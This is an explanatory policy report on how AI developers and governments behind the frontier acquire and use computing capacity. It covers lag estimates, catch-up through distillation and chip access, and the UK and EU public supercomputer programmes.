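# Computing capacity for AI developers behind the frontier: investment decisions and safety trade-offs

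## Who trails the AI frontier, and what does computing capacity buy?

Computing capacity, or compute for short, means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The AI frontier means the most capable systems at a given time, and also the few companies that build them. A trailing developer, or follower, is a company or national programme whose best system is clearly less capable than those at the frontier. Followers must decide whether to buy enough chips to chase the leaders or do something cheaper. The decision also involves safety, because followers' capacity may affect how quickly dangerous capabilities spread and whether the leaders feel able to slow down.

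Policy writing often defines the frontier by training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reserves the term for models that use more training compute than any before them and may endanger national security. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. This measure appeals to regulators because it can be known before training, while a model's capabilities often become clear only afterward.

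Training compute is a poor guide to who is ahead, though, and capability is a better one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 topped that scale when it came out in August 2025, yet Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, is below California's threshold. The estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is 3.5 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold, but Grok 3 scored lower than OpenAI's older o1. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so that example shouldn't be given too much weight.

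### Four kinds of follower

Some followers are very large American companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do have the top scores in Epoch's table of May 2026. Meta and xAI come next. A shortage of chips doesn't obviously explain their position, since Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. The distance is also not always large. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, a level Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so this may not be a real gap.

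American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai can buy. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers set during training. The American frontier models are closed, and their developers sell access without releasing the parameters. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore cover much the same models as comparisons of China and the United States.

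Smaller independent firms, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, also trail the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats both as boundary cases because they train and release general-purpose models but, by outside estimates, fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on Epoch's index, compared with about 147 for OpenAI's o3.

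The remaining followers are governments. A middle power is a country with real economic or regulatory weight that hosts no frontier developer. Earlier writers used the term only for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues extend it to any jurisdiction whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models, and their twenty cases include Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile as well as the European Union. Their test is based on training compute and, applied strictly, might also classify China as a middle power, since Epoch estimates that leading Chinese models of late 2025 were trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They exclude China because it and the United States produce most of the strongest models. Several middle powers have programmes to acquire sovereign compute, which is computing capacity that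 a government owns, controls or has secured for national use.

### Training, research and inference

Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which Belfield says is 10,000 times as many as for GPT-2. The largest training runs last months and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing capacity.

Research compute goes into experiments. For example, to test whether a new way of filtering its training text helps, a team might train two small models that differ only in the filter and compare them. Neither model has to be released to customers, and the team may run many such trials before it commits to one large training run.

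Inference compute runs the finished model for users. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had models attempt an attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At advertised prices, a full run cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

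The same chips can do all three jobs because adjusting a model's parameters and applying them both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, it ran the model on rented H200 and B200 processors, which developers also use for training. However, a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, whereas a company can spread inference over many sites. An owner can still move much of its capacity from one use to another within weeks, so serving customers competes with running experiments for the same chips. That competition is intensifying, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A government that buys chips to run AI services for its hospitals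 could also use them to train a model, though perhaps not a large one.

### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

More training compute gives better models at a diminishing rate. Researchers usually describe the relation as a power law, in which a model's prediction error L falls with compute C roughly as

L = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs, and b is small. Take b = 0.05, purely as an illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the error by about 11 per cent. The next 11 per cent takes another factor of ten, so a developer that paid $10 million for the first run pays $100 million for the second and $1 billion for the third. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute. (Real curves also level off towards a floor, which this simple form ignores.)

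Under the same formula, with b at 0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods ends up with an error only about 12 per cent higher. The formula doesn't show whether that difference matters. A small fall in error may be enough to take a model from usually failing at a commercially valuable task to usually succeeding.

In 2024, Belfield estimated that another 10,000-fold increase in training compute after GPT-4 by 2030 would require tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power (about the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. The projection assumes that the trend of the previous decade continues. Belfield says the case for his proposals is much weaker if it doesn't, for instance because better algorithms make large training runs less important.

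### Where the capacity is

As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. That figure is well over a year old, and companies have spent heavily since. The paper puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion, or about 2 per cent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. According to Epoch, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

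The distribution looks even more lopsided at the level of single sites. All the major AI data centres that European operators have publicly reported appear to hold less computing power combined than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major concentration of AI chips in operation. Australia and France have plans for sites on the scale of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), but Winter-Levy judges that these will at best match what industry leaders built years earlier. Followers can't expect to save much by building somewhere cheap, because computing equipment makes up most of the capital cost and sells for similar prices everywhere.

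Companies can rent chips located in other countries. A map of data centres therefore overstates the computing capacity that some host countries control and understates the capacity that some foreign developers can use.

### How far behind the followers are

Distance from the frontier is usually measured as a lag, the number of months between a frontier system and a follower's system of equal measured capability. To calculate the lag for each date, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available, looks back for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and measures the time between the two dates.

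Epoch AI's data give a lag of four, six or seven months for open models in January to May 2026, depending on the definition. The four-month average uses a lenient definition of "not significantly better". Epoch refits its index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and it counts the open model as having caught up if that model wins in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. A stricter rule, which requires the open model's central score to be higher, gives an average of six months. The third figure is based on the average score gap over those months, which was 8 points. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points correspond to about seven months.

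Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, based on data up to December 2025. It counts two models as equal if they score within one point of each other.

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

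p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fitted this to 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) to put them all on one scale, where DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published results imply a gap of about two months. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. Developers can tune their models towards public tests, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some that are not public.

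| Measured by | Systems compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, cyber only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
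| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the followers gained ground on its tests. It warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. The first evidence on this comes from a preliminary joint test, in which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

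Most known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can't score those. AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which makes the lag look longer. A lag of six to eight months therefore looks like a safer estimate than four for the best Chinese and open-weight systems.

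News reports from late 2026 differed on how far Chinese AI models trailed American ones. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were 3 per cent behind, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November of a lag of up to nine months. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 3 per cent is the difference between two scores on one leaderboard, 81.1 and 83.4, and a score difference doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

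### Why months and compute ratios differ

A lag is the time between two developers reaching the same result, while a compute ratio compares how much computing each used. A lag of six months alone therefore doesn't establish how many more chips a follower needs, though people often infer one from the other.

In Epoch's table, Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from about five months later in December, scored 146.5, a difference too small for the index to measure reliably. Estimated training compute was 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2, a ratio of about 120 to 1. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, the ratio could not be inferred from the five-month lag. Both estimates also leave out the research compute behind each model, so the ratio of total compute the two companies used could be quite different.

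A lag also depends on how fast the leaders are moving, so it can change even if neither side gains or loses chips. The 8-point gap of early 2026 equals about seven months at the frontier's present pace of 14 points a year. At 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models that don't reason at length before they answer, the same gap would equal sixteen months.

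## Can a trailing developer catch up without matching the leader's computing capacity?

DeepSeek came within about five months of Grok 4, apparently with a hundredth of the training compute. Followers can do this largely because reproducing something that already exists takes far fewer resources than producing it the first time. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride behind a leader to face less wind. A drafting developer copies proven methods, trains on the leader's outputs and buys the same training materials once they get cheaper.

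### The falling cost of an old frontier

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls every year as developers improve model designs, data quality and training procedures. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they disagree widely about its speed. A 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for language models fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covered only the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large bodies of text. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much faster fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. He measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. He described his analysis as quick and possibly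 wrong in major ways.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each figure includes. A catch-up rate covers the later phases of training and includes savings that only a follower can make, such as learning from a stronger model's answers. A leader can't use those savings to go further, so Scher's figure could be right and still be a poor guide to how fast the frontier will move.

Suppose a follower has one tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for today's frontier falls by a factor g each year. The follower can reproduce today's frontier once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes

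t = ln 10 / ln g years.

If the computing requirement falls threefold a year, it is a third of the original after one year and a ninth after two, so the follower can meet it after about 25 months. If it falls 16-fold a year, the follower can meet it after 10 months. Both figures assume that the follower's capacity stays constant, which is rarely true, so the last column below lets it triple every year (a round number chosen for illustration).

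| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower's compute stays fixed | Follower's compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

With the slow rate and fixed capacity, the delay would be much longer than the six to eight months that seem likely for the best Chinese models. Some mixture of growing capacity and faster catch-up must explain the difference. The formula also ignores the time needed to work out what the leader did and train the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that the training run alone takes about three months.

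A developer that takes ten months to reproduce today's frontier models will still be behind, because the leader will have spent those ten months improving its own. If both keep improving at the same rate, the lag stays constant, but even a constant lag can matter a great deal. For example, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of software task AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a leader seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks more than three times as long as the follower's models can.

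### Copying the method

A leader has to run the experiments that fail as well as the ones that work. Its rivals learn from the release that the result is possible, and they often get some idea of how to achieve it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, with similar performance, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and, more speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Rivals have also followed quickly outside China and in fields other than language models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

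DeepSeek then published R1's parameters and detailed information about its training, which, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, "de-mystified" reasoning models for open-source developers everywhere. Leaders read such publications too. Rhodium Group expected them to keep their budgets and use the more efficient techniques to build bigger models, in which case the ratio between leader and follower doesn't change. Epoch AI makes the same point about researchers who change jobs, since they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers.

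Developers that copy others also still need to experiment. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They presumably wouldn't do this if they could copy a known method.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower can use distillation, which Toner (2026) defined in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. The developer writes a large number of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model and records its responses, ideally including the reasoning. It then trains its own model to produce the same text. CNAS (2026) notes that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones,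 but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

A trailing developer can save computing capacity through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training process rewards successful attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms use more than half their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that distils gets the successful solutions without having to run all the failed attempts. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

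How much compute distillation saves overall depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the savings in initial training compute were several-fold on GPQA, which has hard science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, which has competition problems. The size of the distilled model also matters. On AIME, another mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI reviewed these and a few other results, called the evidence patchy, and tentatively guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

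Distillation requires little data by the standards of AI training. Around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's first detailed report, which Toner summarises, described over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts held by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September 2026, Anthropic was attributing more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. Both counts depend on Anthropic's own judgments about which customers were distilling, and the company has a commercial interest in the issue. In its post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close to the frontier entirely because of talent, export-control loopholes and distillation.

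People who train models professionally tend to be less impressed by distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says his company, Zyphra, also distils because it is much cheaper than hiring human experts to write examples, but that the data mostly serves as a starting point and the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A developer with no training process of its own for some skill can gain a great deal quickly, while much of the rest of distillation is routine cleaning of existing data. On this account, a follower that distils would still have to spend heavily on its own reinforcement learning, though from a better starting point.

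Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to prevent other developers from training models on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be extracting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. ChinaTalk gives several reasons to doubt that these reductions will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

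Hiding the reasoning helps least with programming, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine has to reveal those actions, and the follower can check whether the resulting code works. Distillers also seem to want programming most. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the original 16 million exchanges, concentrated on it.

### Training materials, secrets and chips

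Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass. Leading developers pay specialist suppliers a premium for new ones. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same environments to more buyers some months later, at far lower prices, so a follower that waits gets much the same training for less money. Followers also learn leaders' secrets through spies, stolen model parameters and conversation at parties. It is hard to say how much this helps them, because thieves have good reason to conceal successful thefts.

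Foreign chips add to the follower's compute, whereas the other channels make better use of it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI risk, says about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the limits in the export rules. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, in some cases by replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.

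Renting computing capacity is the largest channel. The export rules didn't stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with a trained model. In a more recent case, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using both banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American developers, as Chris McGuire recounted in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations.

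The US government tightened the rental rules in November 2026. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has already delayed its releases because it lacks chips. If that report is right, drafting hasn't ended Zhipu's dependence on compute.

### How many months is following worth?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the United States. The first figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's seven-month average. The second draws on estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, it expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates, partly from the R1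 experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk adds those 6.5 months to the observed seven to get its second figure.

Two calculations therefore arrive at roughly 13 months, but they no longer agree once unreleased models are counted. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for these models, which makes the real lag nine months. If the compute advantage is still worth 13 months, all forms of following together save only four months, and the estimate of 6.5 months for distillation alone is too high. If 6.5 months is right, China would be more than 15 months behind without distillation, which is further than the compute gap predicts. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following exceeds 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it, and that would make the mismatch larger.

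The conversion from compute to months is even less reliable. A sixteenfold advantage worth 13 months implies that effective compute at the frontier, counting both more chips and better methods, grows about thirteenfold a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written of the United States having five times China's compute, which at the same growth rate would give a lead of about seven and a half months. That is close to the observed lag and leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain. The AI Futures ratio covers whole countries and relies on chip spending in 2025, so IFP's comparison of leading developers is probably better for this purpose. But the estimated lead is too sensitive to the choice of ratio to rely on heavily.

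Some of the other published figures share evidence, so they add less support than independent estimates would. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, but this is IFP's estimate in different units. Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving is compatible with IFP's but draws on the same R1 experiments. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, as estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the present gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies a gap of less than a year.

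All these calculations credit distillation with progress that might have other causes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that R1's efficiency came primarily from a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents was homegrown. The recent crackdown may eventually provide a partial test. If the flow of distilled data stays 90 per cent lower and Chinese models still keep pace, IFP's estimate was too high. Ahmed's report of a possible nine-month lag isn't yet a test, because the new limits on chips arrived at nearly the same time and could also explain the lag.

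In a LessWrong post of 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States. They put smuggled chips in the second group, together with distillation, purchased environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that Chinese developers get from using American models in their work. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months applies if China can no longer learn from American developers but keeps its foreign chips, so it doesn't show how China would do on domestic chips alone.

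The difference could be large. If Chinese developers lost two-thirds of their compute, roughly the share that American chips are expected to provide by the end of 2027, IFP's ratio would rise from 16 to 48. The same conversion would then give a gap of about 18 months before accounting for any distillation. This is a rough extension of an already uncertain method, but the estimate of 13 or 14 months doesn't show China's position without American help, because it still includes the compute from American chips, a major form of that help.

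Following the leaders probably saves the Chinese developers several months, and distillation is probably the largest part of what they learn from them. The evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as 6.5 months.

### What following cannot supply

Even a perfect copy of a frontier model needs chips to run on. Kimi K3 is free to download, but its parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the browser maker Mozilla recommends serving it on 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. So a government that can download a near-frontier model may only be able to afford to run a considerably weaker one.

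Export controls have a similar effect at the level of a country. Lennart Heim argued in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that the controls are much better at constraining a whole ecosystem than at stopping an individual training run. A company short of chips can use most of them to train one flagship model, but it then has few left to serve customers or run the next round of experiments.

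A follower would need those experiments to overtake the leaders. Epoch AI argues that, of the ways to make limited compute go further, only finding new methods faster than the leaders could put a follower ahead, and that compute helps with this too, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at large scale. Scarcity does encourage ingenuity, and others have adopted techniques that DeepSeek produced, but OpenAI and Google, with far more compute, developed modern large language models and reasoning models. Frontier developers can also run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, an advantage that Epoch considers small so far but expects to grow.

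A follower also depends on what the leaders choose to release. If they keep their strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers, the follower has less to distil. Some Chinese executives worry about this dependence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that China would remain a follower forever unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling any outside model. One report said the ban was meant to avoid trouble with the White House. Another, published by the Chinese outlet LatePost and cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, paraphrased Zhang as saying that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass Claude.

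## What have governments behind the frontier built?

A follower that has copied a frontier model still needs chips to run it, and many governments now pay for some. They announce their programmes in different units (pounds, megawatts, chips, calculations per second), which are easier to compare when all are converted to chips. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put one American site, Colossus 2, at about 550,000 current-generation chips. They estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts and cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A megawatt therefore supports very roughly 550 to 770 chips.

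Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, so even this site belongs to a follower.

Ownership matters as well as size because a government can decide who uses a supercomputer it owns. If a foreign company builds a data centre in the country, the government has some legal authority over the site, but the company chooses the customers. Ministers often combine both kinds of capacity when they announce national totals.

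### The United Kingdom

The British government owns its main AI machines and built them mostly for researchers. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) committed up to £2 billion by 2030. More than £1 billion of that is for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, and up to £750 million is for a general scientific supercomputer in Edinburgh, planned for 2027.

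The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million and is already running. It consists of Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,400 Nvidia "superchips", each combining a graphics processing unit (GPU) with an ordinary processor. It has about 1 per cent as many chips as Colossus 2, and its chips are older.

The government plans to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOP is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. Twenty Isambards would supply 420 exaFLOPS with about 108,000 chips, a fifth of the number at Colossus 2 in 2026. Newer chips are faster, so the actual expansion will need fewer.

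Universities have been the heaviest users so far. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, counted 414 projects at 43 universities (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). About two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations, though they were judging their own work. The government also reserves capacity for its AI Security Institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British companies.

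A few start-ups also use Isambard-AI. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), written by a member of the machine's staff, mentions one that serves models to customers and another that builds biological models for research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. Hazell also describes Cosine, which is training a coding model for British banks, defence firms and others, due in late 2026. He calls it a frontier model. It would be surprising if it reached the frontier, given the size of the public machines, but Cosine's backers may be happy with a weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off.

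In April 2026 the UK government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in start-ups and gives them computing time. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the autumn Budget allocated the fund another £60 million for physical and industrial AI. In November the fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British chip designer.

Demand for the fund's computing time seems to be well above supply. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion piece by an employee of a company that sells computing capacity. Isambard-AI can supply about 47 million chip hours a year running nonstop, so those applications would fill it for 17 months. Applicants may well ask for more than they need, but London Economics also found early signs that AIRR was running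 short of capacity, after a first phase in which it had enough for everyone.

Official estimates of national demand are harder to use. Technopolis, another consultancy, told the government that national systems meet around 15 per cent of British demand for advanced compute, and that total demand is 33 billion to 40 billion GPU hours a year. These figures are inconsistent, because 15 per cent of even the lower total is about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The 15 per cent probably reflects who answered the survey, since Technopolis warned that users of national facilities were likely to be over-represented. Its forecast that demand will reach 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 also deserves a lot of caution, because meeting that demand would take about 125 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running non-stop.

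The later stages have a mixed record. Salmon says the current Labour government and its predecessor argued at length about whether there was money for the Edinburgh machine. In June 2026 ministers announced another AI supercomputer for AIRR, costing £750 million, but it isn't due until 2030. Cambridge has opened Zenith, a £36 million upgrade with about six times Dawn's performance. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer rankings in a year. Its actual position is much lower, because the rankings leave out most of the big companies' AI sites.

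DSIT forecasts that Britain will need at least 6,000 megawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, about three times the data centre capacity it had in 2025. It expects private investors, not the government, to build nearly all of this. The government helps them with land and power through AI Growth Zones. The cloud company Nebius has pledged roughly £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027. That capacity is enough for 36,000 to 50,000 chips, at least six times as many as Isambard-AI has.

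### The European Union

The EU's AI factories are publicly funded supercomputers with support staff, mostly for researchers and small companies. Under a separate programme, private consortia would build AI gigafactories, which would be several times larger.

The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, chose the first seven AI factory sites, a €1.5 billion investment, and promised the machines by the end of 2026, Data Center Dynamics reported. The programme has since grown to 19 factories in 16 countries. EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* puts the total commitment, including some smaller sites, at over €2.6 billion.

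Some of the machines are arriving late in that schedule. EuroHPC JU (2026) signed the contract for HammerHAI, the German machine, only in March 2026. w.media's *HammerHAI Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) describes it as the programme's first standalone supercomputer, with a peak performance of 15 exaFLOPS for running models. That figure may not be comparable with AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS, because peak ratings depend heavily on the precision of the arithmetic.

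The European think tank interface found in a case study of Poland that start-ups want public compute, but that the EU's AI factories only partly match what they want.

The gigafactories are Europe's attempt at something closer to frontier scale. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes a plan for four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. Together they would have at least 600,000 chips, slightly more than Colossus 2 already has. Woodward and Rogoyski treat 100,000 chips as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, so one of the larger sites could in principle host a serious training run. But the leaders would have expanded further by the time it opened. SpaceXAI has said it intends to expand Colossus 2 to a million chips.

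European governments will sign contracts to buy computing time at these sites rather than own them, which gives the owners a guaranteed customer. Up to €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from national budgets, is meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Commission originally intended to provide €20 billion of public money.

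Much less of the money is certain. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and the rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that member states haven't agreed. Eighteen governments have promised roughly €3 billion between them, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays Politico's reporting. Nine others have promised nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

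The firm money also buys sites much smaller than the headline size. Each of the four smaller projects can receive up to €100 million from the EU in a first phase and up to €400 million more in a second, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In the first phase, they need only match Europe's most powerful AI factory. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the full size at three to four times that factory, which puts the starting size at about 25,000 chips, or 5 per cent of Colossus 2.

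The Commission has delayed the programme repeatedly. It planned to invite bids at the end of 2025 but did so on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is not strong evidence of failure, because consortia rarely submit a multibillion-euro bid three weeks early. But in November the organisers extended the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and then extended the one for the larger sites to 30 December 2026.

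Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the first delay very regrettable, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, which leaves little time after the February deadline.

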